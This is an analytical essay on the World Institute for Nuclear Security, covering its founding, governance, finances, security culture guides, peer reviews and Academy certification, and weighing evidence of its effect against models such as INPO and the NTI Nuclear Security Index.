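# The World Institute for Nuclear Security as a Model for Training and Certifying Security Professionals

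## What WINS is and why it was founded

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) is a non-governmental organisation in Vienna that opened in 2008 and serves the people who protect nuclear and other radioactive material. It holds workshops, publishes guides to good practice and, through its Academy, certifies individuals by examination. Membership is voluntary, and WINS has no authority over the sites where its members work. Its history is therefore evidence about what a profession can do for its own standards when nobody compels it. That evidence is also relevant to laboratories that store dangerous pathogens and companies that build advanced AI, because they too hold things that a thief could use to do great harm.

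### Nuclear security before 2008

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material, while nuclear safety concerns accidents. A cooling pump that fails because a bearing wore out is a safety matter, but if an employee wrecks the pump on purpose, it is a security matter, even though the reactor may suffer the same damage. Safety and security measures can also conflict. For example, a door that opens freely in a fire also opens freely for someone leaving with stolen material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear security guidance to states, therefore asks them in *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013) to design both kinds of measure together.

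Safety engineers make other nuclear plants safer when they tell them about a faulty valve. Security managers cannot share problems as freely, because describing a gap in the fence may help an intruder. Roger Howsley, who became the first head of WINS after 27 years at British Nuclear Fuels, told World Nuclear News for *WINS for security cooperation* (2008) that security staff sometimes faced restrictions on communicating. They also had fewer chances for professional development than their colleagues in safety.

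Each state was, and still is, responsible for protecting its own nuclear material. In guidance from before 2008, the IAEA placed this responsibility "entirely" on the national government and limited its own role to making recommendations. The government set the design basis threat, a description of the sort of attacker its sites had to withstand. A national regulator checked the operator's plans against that description, and the operator hired the guards and built the barriers. The IAEA helps national policymakers and experts when they ask. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that a state is not diverting material to weapons, and they do not assess the quality of the guards.

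International law added little in 2008. According to the IAEA, the only legally binding international undertaking on physical protection was a convention in force since 1987, which covered nuclear material in international transport but not nuclear facilities or material in domestic use and storage. The parties adopted an amendment to extend it in July 2005, but two-thirds of them had to ratify it, and it did not take effect until 2016.

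### The case for a new institute

The idea for WINS came from Charles Curtis, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity that works to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. In 2005 he proposed it to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a professional society for people who account for and guard nuclear material. Four years later, in *NTI President Charles B. Curtis speaks at the 50th Annual meeting*, he said that governments had had no formal plan to identify the world's best practices in nuclear security and no plan to put them in place at every site. He thought that regulators could not do this efficiently enough and that the nuclear community could do it voluntarily. He did not say why he doubted regulators, but a plausible reason is that a regulator's authority ends at the border and an operator may hesitate to discuss its weak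 points with an official who can penalise it.

Sam Nunn, a former US senator and NTI's co-chairman, argued the case in public, starting from the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Remarks by Former Senator Sam Nunn at the World Institute for Nuclear Security* (2018), he said the attacks brought the need to secure nuclear material "into sharp focus". Al-Qaeda had reportedly wanted a nuclear weapon since the early 1990s, and Curtis recalled that the chair and vice chair of the commission on the attacks both considered nuclear terrorism the greatest threat to the United States.

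In an article for the Council of American Ambassadors, *The World Institute for Nuclear Security*, Nunn wrote that hundreds of facilities worldwide held the material terrorists needed, and that terrorists would go to the most vulnerable site rather than the one with the most material. Global security was therefore "only as strong as the weakest link in the chain". Even a country with excellent guards remains exposed to a bomb made from material stolen elsewhere, and raising the average standard does little good if the worst sites stay as they are.

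The other part of the argument came from nuclear safety. American power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and operators worldwide followed with the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Both bodies arrange for experts to visit one another's plants and discuss faults in confidence. World Nuclear News, the industry's own news service, credited them with improving safety, output and profit at the same time. Nuclear security had no such body, and Nunn warned repeatedly against waiting for a "security Chernobyl" before creating one. In *NTI Co-Chairman Sam Nunn speaks at the American Nuclear Society Annual Meeting* (2009), he acknowledged that INPO and WANO had both helped to develop the concept.

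These arguments are persuasive about the danger and the need for a new institution, but less so about the remedy. If overall security depends on the worst-protected site, a voluntary body has to attract the managers who have shown the least interest in security, and they are the least likely to volunteer. The founders seem to have seen this difficulty, but neither Nunn nor Curtis explained what would lead a reluctant site to join. Nunn's "ultimate goal" was for every institution responsible for nuclear or radioactive material to take part. Curtis urged INMM's members to help build WINS quickly so that it would include "those who have the most to learn" along with those who had the most to teach.

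### From proposal to launch

INMM responded to the 2005 appeal by forming a committee of its senior fellows. A coordinating committee followed, with representatives of INMM, NTI and the US Department of Energy, and a series of workshops produced a business plan.

The organisers also had to answer the objection that people who guard plutonium cannot safely share information. Howsley told World Nuclear News that they could discuss management strategies and ways of working while leaving out the specifics of any site's defences. The organisers tried this in a pilot programme in Norway, at workshops in Baden and Prague, and at the first WINS workshop proper, in Britain in May 2009. Curtis reported that Howsley concluded each time that it worked. Howsley was judging his own events, but WINS has since used the method in meetings for many years.

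WINS was launched in Vienna on 29 September 2008, during the General Conference, the annual meeting of IAEA member states. The IAEA (2008) announced a joint news conference by Nunn, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei and US energy secretary Samuel Bodman. NTI's press release that day, *WINS is Launched in Vienna*, listed the initial funding. NTI committed 3 million dollars from a Peter G. Peterson Foundation grant, the US Department of Energy matched it, and Norway gave 100,000 dollars so that security professionals from developing countries could take part. Bodman (2008), in *World Institute for Nuclear Security Launch*, called the American share "an investment I consider to be most worthwhile" and encouraged other governments and private companies to contribute. WINS says Canada also provided a founding grant.

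WINS was meant to focus first on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can be used to build a nuclear bomb, and later on other radioactive material. It became a legal entity on 31 October 2008, when it entered the Austrian register of associations. Austria recognised it as an international non-governmental organisation in September 2010, according to its *Governing Statute of the World Institute for Nuclear Security* (2018).

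### Division of labour with the IAEA

The founders chose Vienna so that WINS would be near the IAEA, and they promised not to duplicate the agency's work. The two bodies mostly address different audiences. According to WINS, the IAEA deals with member states and covers the whole nuclear field, while WINS deals only with security and with practitioners, meaning operators, regulators, transport firms, suppliers, and users of radioactive sources outside the nuclear industry. Regulators belong to both audiences because they are part of the state and also practitioners. ElBaradei welcomed the arrangement, arguing that effective security needs the full support of operators, whom an intergovernmental agency reaches less directly.

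The two also differ on whether to promote nuclear energy. The IAEA's statute commits the agency to enlarging the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. WINS's *Articles of Association 2022* (2022) commit it to neutrality on promoting nuclear energy and technology.

WINS has no enforcement powers. It cannot enter a site uninvited, fine an operator or suspend a licence. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), WINS reviews site security on a commercial basis, but the results belong solely to the organisation under review. The only penalty in the WINS code of conduct is exclusion from membership. The code covers honesty, copyright and the handling of confidential information, so a member with poor security at its site has not broken any WINS rule.

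Howsley said at the launch that WINS would "fill dangerous gaps in existing government and international regulatory efforts". WINS could fill gaps in knowledge. The IAEA has also drawn attention to legal gaps, which exist because a number of states have not joined the relevant agreements or have not implemented them in national law. WINS can do little more about these than advise officials from such states who attend a workshop.

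### Members, governance and money

In July 2009 WINS had applications from more than 30 countries. Nunn reported that it had over 5,000 members in 139 countries by its tenth anniversary, and at the end of 2025 WINS counted 10,406 members in 169 countries. Joining is free. Staff check each applicant's credentials in two stages, after which members can use the library and enrol in the Academy.

These totals are impressive for a small organisation, but they count individuals, whereas Nunn's goal concerned institutions. The weakest-link argument depends on the share of the world's nuclear sites that take part, which cannot be calculated from a count of individuals. Most members do not work at such sites. WINS promises in its articles "a particular focus on industry and end users", yet no category exceeds 17 percent in the 2025 breakdown by type of organisation. People from industry and end users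 are therefore about one member in six at most, and the rest come from regulators, universities, police forces, consultancies and elsewhere.

Members have little say in how WINS is run. At the launch, NTI said that the institute would be accountable to its membership, its board and its participants. Under the 2018 statute, however, the board appointed its own new members, and ordinary members had no rights over management. Under the 2022 articles, a general assembly of voting members now elects the board for two-year terms, but the board decides, "in its sole and unlimited discretion", who becomes a voting member. People who register on the website join the WINS network but do not become members of the association.

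At the end of 2025, the board had five members: two retired ambassadors, a former IAEA deputy director general, an executive of the uranium enrichment company Urenco and an executive of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. John Barrett, one of the ambassadors and a former head of the Canadian Nuclear Association, chaired it. Lars van Dassen ran the institute as executive director, and the staff list had 17 names, including his.

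The table of income and expenses in WINS's 2025 report is headed "2024", but *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives different figures under the same heading. The later table probably shows 2025 figures, and someone forgot to change the heading. Auditors may instead have revised the 2024 figures, which WINS had published before the audit was finished. But that would mean WINS gave no 2025 income on a page about its 2025 accounts.

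| Euros | 2024 report | 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 4,049,078 | 3,908,356 |
| of which from delivered programmes | 3,576,155 | 3,538,269 |
| of which donations and other income | 472,923 | 370,087 |
| Expenses | 3,650,587 | 3,782,995 |
| Restricted programme funding held at year end | 4,132,761 | 2,749,150 |
| Operating reserves at year end | 150,000 | 150,000 |

On that reading, about nine-tenths of income in 2025 came from delivered programmes, which are projects and services that funders or customers had paid for. WINS names public bodies in Norway, Sweden and Canada among its supporters that year, and an outside auditor checks its compliance with the US rules on federal grants. The operating reserve would cover two weeks of spending, or between five and six weeks with the roughly 252,000 euros of unrestricted money that WINS also held for its own development. Most of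 its money in the bank was for programmes it had not yet delivered, and that sum fell by a third in a year.

The founders had hoped for a larger budget. Arnaudo reported in *New Global Nuclear Security Institute Formed*, for the magazine *Arms Control Today*, that backers expected an annual budget of 6 million dollars to reach roughly 8 million within two to five years. (The 6 million matches the two founding grants so closely that it may not have been a yearly figure.) Income in 2025 was little more than half of that 8 million, before adjusting for inflation. The founders also expected the nuclear industry to contribute, but WINS was still building a corporate membership programme in 2025. Curtis told INMM in 2009 that joining would cost nothing "for the next year and a half". Membership has remained free for individuals, which helps explain both why the membership list is so long and why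 WINS depends on grants.

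## How WINS shares practice and certifies people

Most results of WINS's workshops, guides and site reviews stay private. Workshop participants keep what others tell them confidential, a site that grades itself with a guide keeps the grade to itself, and a site that pays for a review owns the report. The Academy's certificates, each issued to a named person, are the only regular output that an outsider can inspect.

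### Workshops and the code of conduct

WINS held 17 events in 2025, ten in person and seven online, and 713 people took part. Regulators and their technical advisers made up 30 percent of participants, and industry made up 29 percent. Attendance is free. Some events include exercises as well as talks. At a cybersecurity workshop in Mexico, participants played the part of outside evaluators, and in Vienna a group discussed how to protect radioactive sources during a war. Invented scenarios let participants debate what to do without describing their own defences.

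Under WINS's *Members' Code of Conduct and Confidentiality*, members should pass on sensitive information from workshops, online forums and private conversations only if the person who shared it agrees. That person also decides what needs protection, for how long, who may see it and how they must handle it. Exclusion from WINS is a mild penalty for a leak, especially since membership is free. National secrecy laws and the fear of losing a job probably deter members more. Members also decide how much to reveal, so they have little reason to describe a weakness that could hurt them.

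WINS has become stricter about what it keeps. The *Members' Code of Conduct and Confidentiality* of 2012 allowed it to hold some sensitive records if it kept them to a minimum and protected them. WINS now says that it never acquires, stores or shares sensitive information about its members. A breach of its computers should therefore not expose a list of weak sites, but WINS also cannot build a detailed record of what goes wrong and where. In its guide to security culture, WINS recommends that each country create a database of security incidents and the lessons from them. Under its present policy, WINS itself could hold only a sanitised version of such a database.

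### Best practice guides

WINS publishes its advice in best practice guides. Each guide covers one topic and includes a self-assessment questionnaire and a maturity scale, on which an organisation rates its own level. One example is the January 2016 edition of *Nuclear Security Culture*, which WINS revised after a Harvard workshop on the subject. The guide defines security culture as the beliefs, understandings and practices that people bring to security at work, from the board to the general workforce.

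In this account, beliefs and values shape attitudes, and attitudes show up in behaviour. The two most important beliefs are that credible threats to nuclear material exist at all times and that security plays a vital part in countering them. WINS argues that an effective culture cannot exist without these beliefs. An employee who thinks nobody would ever attack the site will see a locked door as a nuisance and prop it open.

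Much of the advice is about making secure behaviour easier. A door should lock by itself, so that nobody has to remember to do it. Staff should be able to flag rules that seem pointless, and managers should act on the suggestions and publicise what they did. WINS also wants managers to set up "red teams", groups of employees who think like attackers and look for ways in. Except in cases of wilful misconduct or repeated negligence, managers should treat a reported mistake as something to learn from, because employees who expect punishment stop reporting.

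To find out what employees actually believe, WINS offers a survey of 20 statements. Employees mark their agreement with each on a scale from 1 to 9, or answer "don't know". The statements include:

- "Senior management think that security is important."
- "My managers sometimes expect me to take shortcuts" that break the security rules.
- "It would be easy to steal things from this site undetected."

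Disagreement is the good answer to about a third of the statements, which helps to catch people who tick "strongly agree" every time. WINS chose the statements to match the traits of a healthy safety culture that INPO, the American power companies' institute, had already published.

The security department should not run the survey, because it has an interest in the answers. Employees put anonymous paper forms in collection boxes within 48 hours. Senior managers see the results first, within four to six weeks, and line managers brief the workforce within three months. WINS advises managers to keep the regulator informed about the site's culture and to assume that the results will eventually become public. The guide does not require sites to send their survey results to WINS.

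WINS calculates that at a site with 1,000 workers, 285 completed forms give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That holds only if the workers who reply resemble those who do not. Employees who resent security may be the most likely to throw the form away, which would make the site look better than it is.

The guide ends with the maturity scale. WINS has since renamed the levels. The last column of the table gives the newer names, which come from WINS's *Methodology for assessing the effectiveness of security arrangements at gamma irradiation facilities* (2024), a document for plants that use radioactive cobalt to sterilise goods.

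| Level | Name in 2016 | What the culture looks like | Name in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | World class | The board oversees a written policy, and all staff give security the same priority as safety | Resilient |
| 2 | Highly effective | Most staff think security is important, and managers test the arrangements | Proactive |
| 3 | Good | A senior committee oversees security, and most staff are ready to take some responsibility | Compliant |
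| 4 | Developing | Managers see security as a matter of obeying the regulator, and staff find the rules intrusive | Reactive |
| 5 | Ineffective | Managers want compliance at minimum cost, and nobody takes shortcuts seriously | Vulnerable |

A site whose managers care only about satisfying the regulator is therefore one level above the lowest. In the 2024 document, WINS treats level 3 as the minimum and encourages sites to reach level 2, so it expects them to do more than obey the law.

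The numbered levels are less exact than they look. The 2024 document has one scale for physical protection and another for the whole facility, and almost the same wording appears at different levels on each. A plant that meets only the basic rules, where the safety and security departments rarely talk and managers rarely test the system, is at level 4 on the physical protection scale but level 3 on the whole-facility scale. The same plant could therefore be rated acceptable or unacceptable, depending on which scale the assessor uses.

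Self-assessment has the same weakness as voluntary membership, because managers on level 5, who do not believe in the threat, are unlikely to pick up the guide. Instead of relying on their goodwill, WINS uses the culture guide to urge regulators to require every site director to create a programme for assessing and strengthening security culture, and to report on it regularly.

### Peer reviews

Outside reviewers are a check on managers who rate themselves too generously. The method for cobalt plants, which WINS wrote with the International Irradiation Association and revised after a trial assessment in 2022, explains how such a review works. Planning starts a few months ahead. The host agrees the scope with a team of one to three reviewers and may exclude some areas. Reviewers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive anything, and the regulator may require proof of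 their security clearances. The host can then send them a general, unclassified description of the plant.

The visit lasts up to two days. In the sample timetable, the reviewers spend the first day reading the security plan, walking around the perimeter and the irradiator building, testing sensors and checking the arrangements with the police. They also ask whether the site has timed how long a thief would need to remove a source and compared that with the police response time, because alarms and cameras can record a theft but not stop it if the police arrive too late.

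On the second day, the reviewers look at staff vetting and computer security and interview five employees. They choose the five themselves so that managers cannot put forward only their best people. WINS warns reviewers that staff at these plants tend to think the sources protect themselves because they are so hard to remove. Reviewers who encounter this belief can describe a few basic ways a theft might happen.

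The reviewers rate up to seven areas on the five-level scale: governance, physical protection, incident response, culture, cybersecurity, information security and personnel security. They also list the problems in order of urgency. In the sample report, for example, the plant keeps its tools for installing cobalt sources in an unsecured area, and the reviewers recommend locking up the tools. After the review, the host draws up a plan with costs, dates and the people responsible, and considers another assessment within 12 to 24 months.

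Nobody may quote or circulate the written report without the host's approval, and the reviewers destroy or return any sensitive files. If they find a possible breach of regulations, WINS expects the host to correct it immediately and to inform the authorities "as appropriate". The reviewers also agree not to discuss their findings with third parties. These rules make it easier for a nervous operator to let reviewers in. But unless the host shares the report, it can't create outside pressure to fix problems or reassure anyone else that security is good.

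In 2018 WINS had larger plans for peer review and was developing a programme with help from WANO, an association whose members send experts to visit one another's nuclear power plants. The public record of that work is a set of documents, including three listed in WINS's *Performance & Evaluation Series* on corporate security assurance (April 2018), radioactive sources in medicine (September 2018) and training centres (April 2019). *Peer Review of Corporate Security Assurance* describes how to review sites ranging from power plants to research reactors, while *Guidelines for Conducting Peer Reviews of NSSCs* helps nuclear security training centres assess themselves or one another. WINS has since added the method for cobalt plants and three tools on gender equality and inclusion, but no further guidance on reviewing power plants.

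Organisations can still buy a review from WINS, which describes the service in its 2025 report but does not say how many reviews it carried out. WINS acknowledges on its website that in nuclear security "very few avenues exist for industry-to-industry peer reviews", so nothing on the scale of WANO's system seems to have emerged. One possible reason, according to the cobalt document, is that companies in the same industry may find reciprocal visits difficult because they would expose commercial as well as security matters to one another.

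### A candidate's route through the Academy

WINS announced the Academy at the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, one of a series of meetings of world leaders. It launched the first courses at the next summit, in the Netherlands in March 2014, according to Battistella, Johnson and Howsley, who all worked for WINS.

Someone seeking a certificate, such as the safety manager of a research reactor, first joins WINS and then chooses from nine modules. One covers the fundamentals. The other eight cover transport, cybersecurity, radioactive sources, governance, regulation, incident management, programme management, and security for scientists, technicians and engineers. WINS requires no prior knowledge, so candidates can start with a specialised module.

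She picks programme management. WINS recommends it for people who have professional experience or have taken the foundation module, but it does not insist on either. The four units cover:

- international agreements, organisations and initiatives
- the state's duty to understand the threat and the regulator's duty to check that operators comply
- the operator's own responsibilities and the tools for meeting them
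- human performance, and security over the whole life of a facility

The module also draws on real incidents. She studies alone, online or from a textbook, and has six months to finish.

The full package of online access, textbook and examination costs 900 euros, up from 500 on an earlier WINS price list. A candidate may not have to pay, because WINS awards scholarships at its discretion. In 2025 it gave out 343 scholarships and sold 96 full courses.

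Pearson VUE, a commercial testing company, runs the exam at its test centres. Candidates can also take it at home or in the office under remote supervision, an option WINS introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic, as it explained in *Online exams now available*. The safety manager has 45 minutes to answer multiple-choice questions, which appear in random order, and gets another 15 if English is not her first language. A retake costs 300 euros.

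WINS mentions a pass grade in its description of the module but does not say what it is. The certification section of its 2025 report lists 546 scheduled examinations and 326 certifications, but no pass rate. The ratio of certifications to scheduled examinations is about 60 percent, which is at best a rough guide to the pass rate, since some candidates miss their examination and some certifications may be renewals that did not involve one.

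If she passes, she receives a certificate and a digital badge as a Certified Nuclear Security specialised Professional (CNSsP). The foundation module would have made her a Certified Nuclear Security fundamentals Professional (CNSfP). Either credential lasts five years, up from three in 2017. WINS reminds holders to think about renewal a year before expiry. To renew, they can study a new module or complete a form called the Continued Certification Assessment.

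The certificate is evidence that its holder knew the material on the day of the examination. A multiple-choice examination cannot test whether she would challenge a senior colleague who walked through a gate without a badge. WINS also sells the examination separately, so a candidate can take it without studying the module, though WINS advises against this.

The credential also requires less than it used to. To become a Certified Nuclear Security Professional, a candidate once had to pass two examinations, one on the foundation module and one on an elective, but now has to pass only one. WINS says that it has not changed the rigour of the modules or examinations. That may be true of each examination, but a person can now become a "specialised" professional without passing the one on the foundation module.

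### What stands behind the certificate

Specialists from around the world help WINS write the modules. WINS develops the examination questions with learning technologists and test developers, following the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which are professional guidelines for making tests fair and valid.

WINS is also itself certified to two ISO international standards. It has met ISO 9001, on quality management, since 2012. In 2014 it added ISO 29990, for organisations that provide training, and it now holds its successor, ISO 29993. *Promoting Excellence and Demonstrated Competence for Nuclear Security Training* (Johnson, Battistella and Howsley, 2016) states that certification against ISO 9001 and ISO 29990 gives employers "an objective measurement of participants' knowledge". This claims too much, because neither audit measures what a candidate knows. An ISO 9001 auditor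 checks that an organisation has sound procedures and follows them, and the training standards concern the provider. ISO/IEC 17024, a separate standard for bodies that certify people, is not among the certifications that WINS displays on its website.

Governments have also backed the Academy, chiefly through INFCIRC/901, an information circular that the IAEA distributed to its member states. Canada submitted it on 1 December 2016 with the support of 11 other states, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 December 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016). Those states were Britain, Finland, Hungary, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Thailand and the United States. The IAEA circulated the document because Canada asked it to, which does not amount to an endorsement of the certificate.

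The text came from the Nuclear Security Summit in Washington earlier that year. WINS (2017) reported that 12 countries signed it there, but the *Joint Statement on Certified Training* (Nuclear Security Summit, 2016) names only six of them. The others may have joined between the summit and December. Jordan and Romania wrote to the IAEA about the statement in 2017, apparently to add their support, and the IAEA (2017) published Jordan's letter as the first addendum to the circular.

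According to WINS, the signatories promised to help the Academy expand its certification programme through advocacy, support with peer review, and contributions. A government can keep this promise by paying for scholarships, without requiring anyone at its own nuclear sites to sit an examination. The 35 states that signed an earlier statement at the 2014 summit, issued by the IAEA as INFCIRC/869, went further in one respect. They committed to ensuring that people responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent", and to setting standards for selecting, training and certifying staff. But a state could do that with its own courses and examinations.

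WINS wanted requirements as well as promises of support. About 18 months after the launch, Battistella and colleagues called for national requirements to certify managers and practitioners responsible for nuclear security, and they expected certification to become the norm within five to ten years. No state appears to require the WINS credential today, but a few employers have required it. In a 2016 WINS survey, 8 percent of responding certificate holders gave an employer's requirement as one of their reasons for seeking the credential, while 57 percent mentioned a discount or scholarship.

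## What the record shows about voluntary standards

No state requires anyone to take a WINS examination, so WINS has to persuade people that its work is useful. It has good evidence of how much it does, weak evidence that the people it reaches then work differently, and no evidence that nuclear material is harder to steal or sabotage as a result.

### How many people the Academy reaches

When WINS launched its certification programme in 2014, it estimated that more than 200,000 people worldwide were responsible for the security of nuclear and radioactive material. It also put demand at about 20,000 trained professionals a year, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. *Remarks by Former Senator Sam Nunn* gives the number certified by September 2018 as 334. By the end of 2025 the Academy had 1,457 alumni.

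| Academy output | WINS's 2014 estimate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,457 alumni at the end of 2025 | 200,000 people with security duties | 0.7 percent |
| 326 certifications during 2025 | 20,000 trained professionals needed a year | 1.6 percent |

These shares are rough because the estimate is 12 years old and the 200,000 presumably include many guards, who would have little use for a course on governance. People can also train elsewhere, for example at national centres. On the other hand, the alumni include students and perhaps people whose certificates have expired. The alumni network grew by 19 percent in 2025, or about 230 people, so nearly 100 of that year's certifications probably went to people who already had one.

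At the current pace of 326 certifications a year, the Academy would need about 60 years to certify a tenth of 200,000 people. Former WINS staff had expected certification to become the norm by about 2025.

Most of the demand also depends on subsidy. Of the 439 courses WINS provided in 2025, it sold 96 and gave away the rest as scholarships. More employers would presumably pay if they thought certified staff protected their sites better.

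Attendance at events fell by half, from 1,447 people in 2024 to 713 in 2025. One online event on AI, with about 700 registrations, had inflated the 2024 total. Industry's share of participants rose, but the number of people from industry fell.

A small number of certified people could make a large difference if they ran the world's worst-protected sites, but WINS does not publish figures that would show whether they do. In its 2016 surveys, 59 percent of certificate holders had five years' experience or less in nuclear security, so many were probably not yet in management positions.

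### What members say has changed

The most direct evidence that WINS changes security at nuclear sites is one figure from a 2017 survey. Nunn told the tenth-anniversary audience that more than 80 percent of members said they had "modified and improved their security practices" because of WINS. He considered this the institute's most important achievement. But he did not say how many members replied, and the figure can describe only those who did.

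The published results of WINS's two latest surveys contain nothing comparable. About 650 members, or 6 percent of the total, replied in 2025, down from nearly 800 the year before, when WINS had fewer members. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 2025 respondents gave an average of 4.1 to the statement that WINS had strengthened their competence and professionalism. Between 74 and 85 percent endorsed each of four statements about its events and publications, including one about being better able to fulfil their security responsibilities. These results are encouraging, but members can feel more able to do their jobs without changing anything at work.

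Active members were also far more likely to reply to the survey, and they are the most likely to have benefited from WINS. WINS distributes the survey through its newsletter, so members who already follow its work are the most likely to see it. At least 31 percent of the 2025 respondents said they had studied an Academy module that year, but WINS gave away or sold only 439 courses in 2025, enough for about 4 percent of its members. Some respondents may have been finishing courses from 2024, but that cannot explain most of the difference.

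WINS also relies on people's accounts of themselves, a problem that a higher response rate would not solve. Its *Certified Nuclear Security Professional (CNSP) Career Report* (2017) draws on three surveys from 2016, with 192 responses. Half of the respondents said that they had received a significant increase in responsibility, and a third that they had moved into a career in nuclear security. One Nigerian official reported joining a committee that was drafting a security policy for the country's nuclear facilities. An outsider could check claims like these, but it would be much harder to check whether certification helped people do their jobs more efficiently. WINS gives the share who said it did as 83 percent on one page and 70 percent on another.

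Another Nigerian alumnus, a scientist, worked in a region where the armed group Boko Haram was active. After the course, the scientist was confident that the centre was "well secured beyond the threat of the terrorist group". The scientist may have been right, but the report mentions no outside test of the claim. WINS teaches that a credible threat exists at all times, so a graduate who thinks a site is beyond the reach of terrorists may not have fully learned this.

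No independent evaluation of WINS's effect on security seems to exist. NTI (2025) called WINS "a bright spot" at a time when other informal nuclear security groups had become less active, but NTI helped to found it.

A national regulator could carry out such an evaluation. It already inspects sites, and it could ask which of them employ certified managers. It could then compare inspection results from before and after those managers took the course, and publish averages without naming sites. The comparison over time would be important because well-run sites may be more likely to send people on courses.

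### What the NTI index measures

The best-known public assessment of how countries protect nuclear material is the NTI Nuclear Security Index, which scores them from 0 to 100. NTI (2026) found a "dramatic deterioration" in Russia and the United States, the two largest holders of weapons-usable material, with 79 percent between them. The American score fell further than any country's ever had between editions, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, had lost some of its independence. Russia lost points chiefly for suspending international cooperation and producing more material. A group of 12 countries made progress.

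NTI had already reported in the 2023 edition of its index that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material had fallen by 2.5 points, the first decline since the index began.

Many governments still do not require basic precautions. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, NTI (2026) counted:

- 26 that require employees at nuclear facilities to report suspicious activity
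- 21 in which a site's guards and outside responders, such as the police, train together every year
- 12 that require a cybersecurity assessment every year

These figures are weak evidence that WINS's years of advice on insiders and cybersecurity have failed, because NTI mainly scores governments' laws and commitments and the conditions in each country, such as corruption and armed conflict. When NTI launched the index in 2012, it said the index was not a "facility-by-facility review". According to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023), reviewing individual sites was "impossible", partly because of national security concerns. The researchers assumed instead that a country with appropriate laws was more likely to have well-protected sites. If every manager at a power plant took a WINS course and security there improved, the country's score would stay the same. A training institute also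 could not have stopped Russia from suspending cooperation.

A rising score would not prove that WINS works either. In the 2023 edition, a government earned a point for contributing to WINS. According to NTI's advice to governments, it could also earn credit by signing INFCIRC/901, the pledge to support certified training, or by requiring extra training or certification for people responsible for security. The effect on the total was small, because contributing to WINS was one of nine voluntary commitments and any six of them earned full marks. Still, any link between support for WINS and a high score would exist partly because NTI counted that support in the score. Countries with good regulators also tend to score well, whether or not they support WINS.

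Kathleen Heppell-Masys, who sits on the WINS board, was also one of 14 experts on the international panel that advised NTI on the 2026 edition of the index. This overlap is another reason not to treat the index as an independent test of WINS, though the panel members served in a personal capacity and it is no reason to doubt the scores.

### The break-in at Y-12

Certifying every manager would not prevent all security failures. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. They had come to protest and stole nothing. Until then, Y-12 had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

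A month later, the US Department of Energy's inspector general published *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex*, which describes "multiple system failures on several levels". Managers had left broken security equipment unrepaired and relied too heavily on temporary substitutes. One contractor ran the site while another supplied the guards, and communication was poor. Federal officials were supposed to oversee the contractors, but under a policy of lighter supervision they relied heavily on the contractors' self-assessments. Some officials believed they could no longer intervene.

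Training might have helped with part of this, since the inspector general also found that staff had misunderstood security procedures. A certified manager at Y-12 would still have needed a repair budget, cooperation from the other contractor and superiors who wanted to hear bad news, none of which an examination can provide. WINS's culture surveys and peer reviews are better suited to such problems because they cover the whole organisation. But managers at a site with an excellent reputation have little reason to ask for an outside review, and they may be reluctant to risk a bad one.

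The break-in at Y-12 is also evidence that compulsion is not enough. The US government owned the site and binding federal rules applied to it, but the rules did not prevent the break-in, partly because the officials responsible for checking compliance had reduced their oversight.

### Why power companies listen to INPO

INPO, the American power companies' safety institute, puts pressure on whole companies. It sends teams of experienced reviewers to each US nuclear power plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a US presidential commission studied this system as a possible model for the oil industry and described it in *Deep Water* (2011).

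INPO shares the grades with the heads of all the power companies at a private meeting, so the chief executive of a badly run plant has to face the others. The others have reason to care, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so poor grades can also cost a company money. If a company still does nothing, the NRC can shut the plant.

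Pressure from other companies might not be enough without the NRC. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years in the 1980s, but the owner did not fix the plant's problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

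WINS lacks all these sources of pressure. Its members are individuals, and a review belongs to the site that paid for it, so chief executives do not see how their competitors did. No insurer appears to base its terms on a WINS review or certificate. Regulators attend WINS workshops, but none punishes a site for ignoring WINS's advice.

WINS would find it hard to copy INPO. INPO deals with one kind of plant, in one country, under one regulator, whereas WINS has members in most countries. A list of sites with poor security grades would also be very useful to a terrorist. A single country could perhaps show such grades to a few executives with security clearances, but WINS could not do so worldwide.

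Even INPO's position may now be weaker. If the NRC is losing its independence, as NTI found, power companies have less to fear when they ignore a bad grade. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) criticised the commission's approach to security in particular. Lyman directs work on nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

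### The case for voluntary work

The founders of WINS meant it to supplement regulation, not replace it. Nunn said in 2018 that its mission "complements the essential regulatory work by governments" and the IAEA's guidance. By that standard, WINS's lack of enforcement powers matters less than whether it adds something that governments do not provide.

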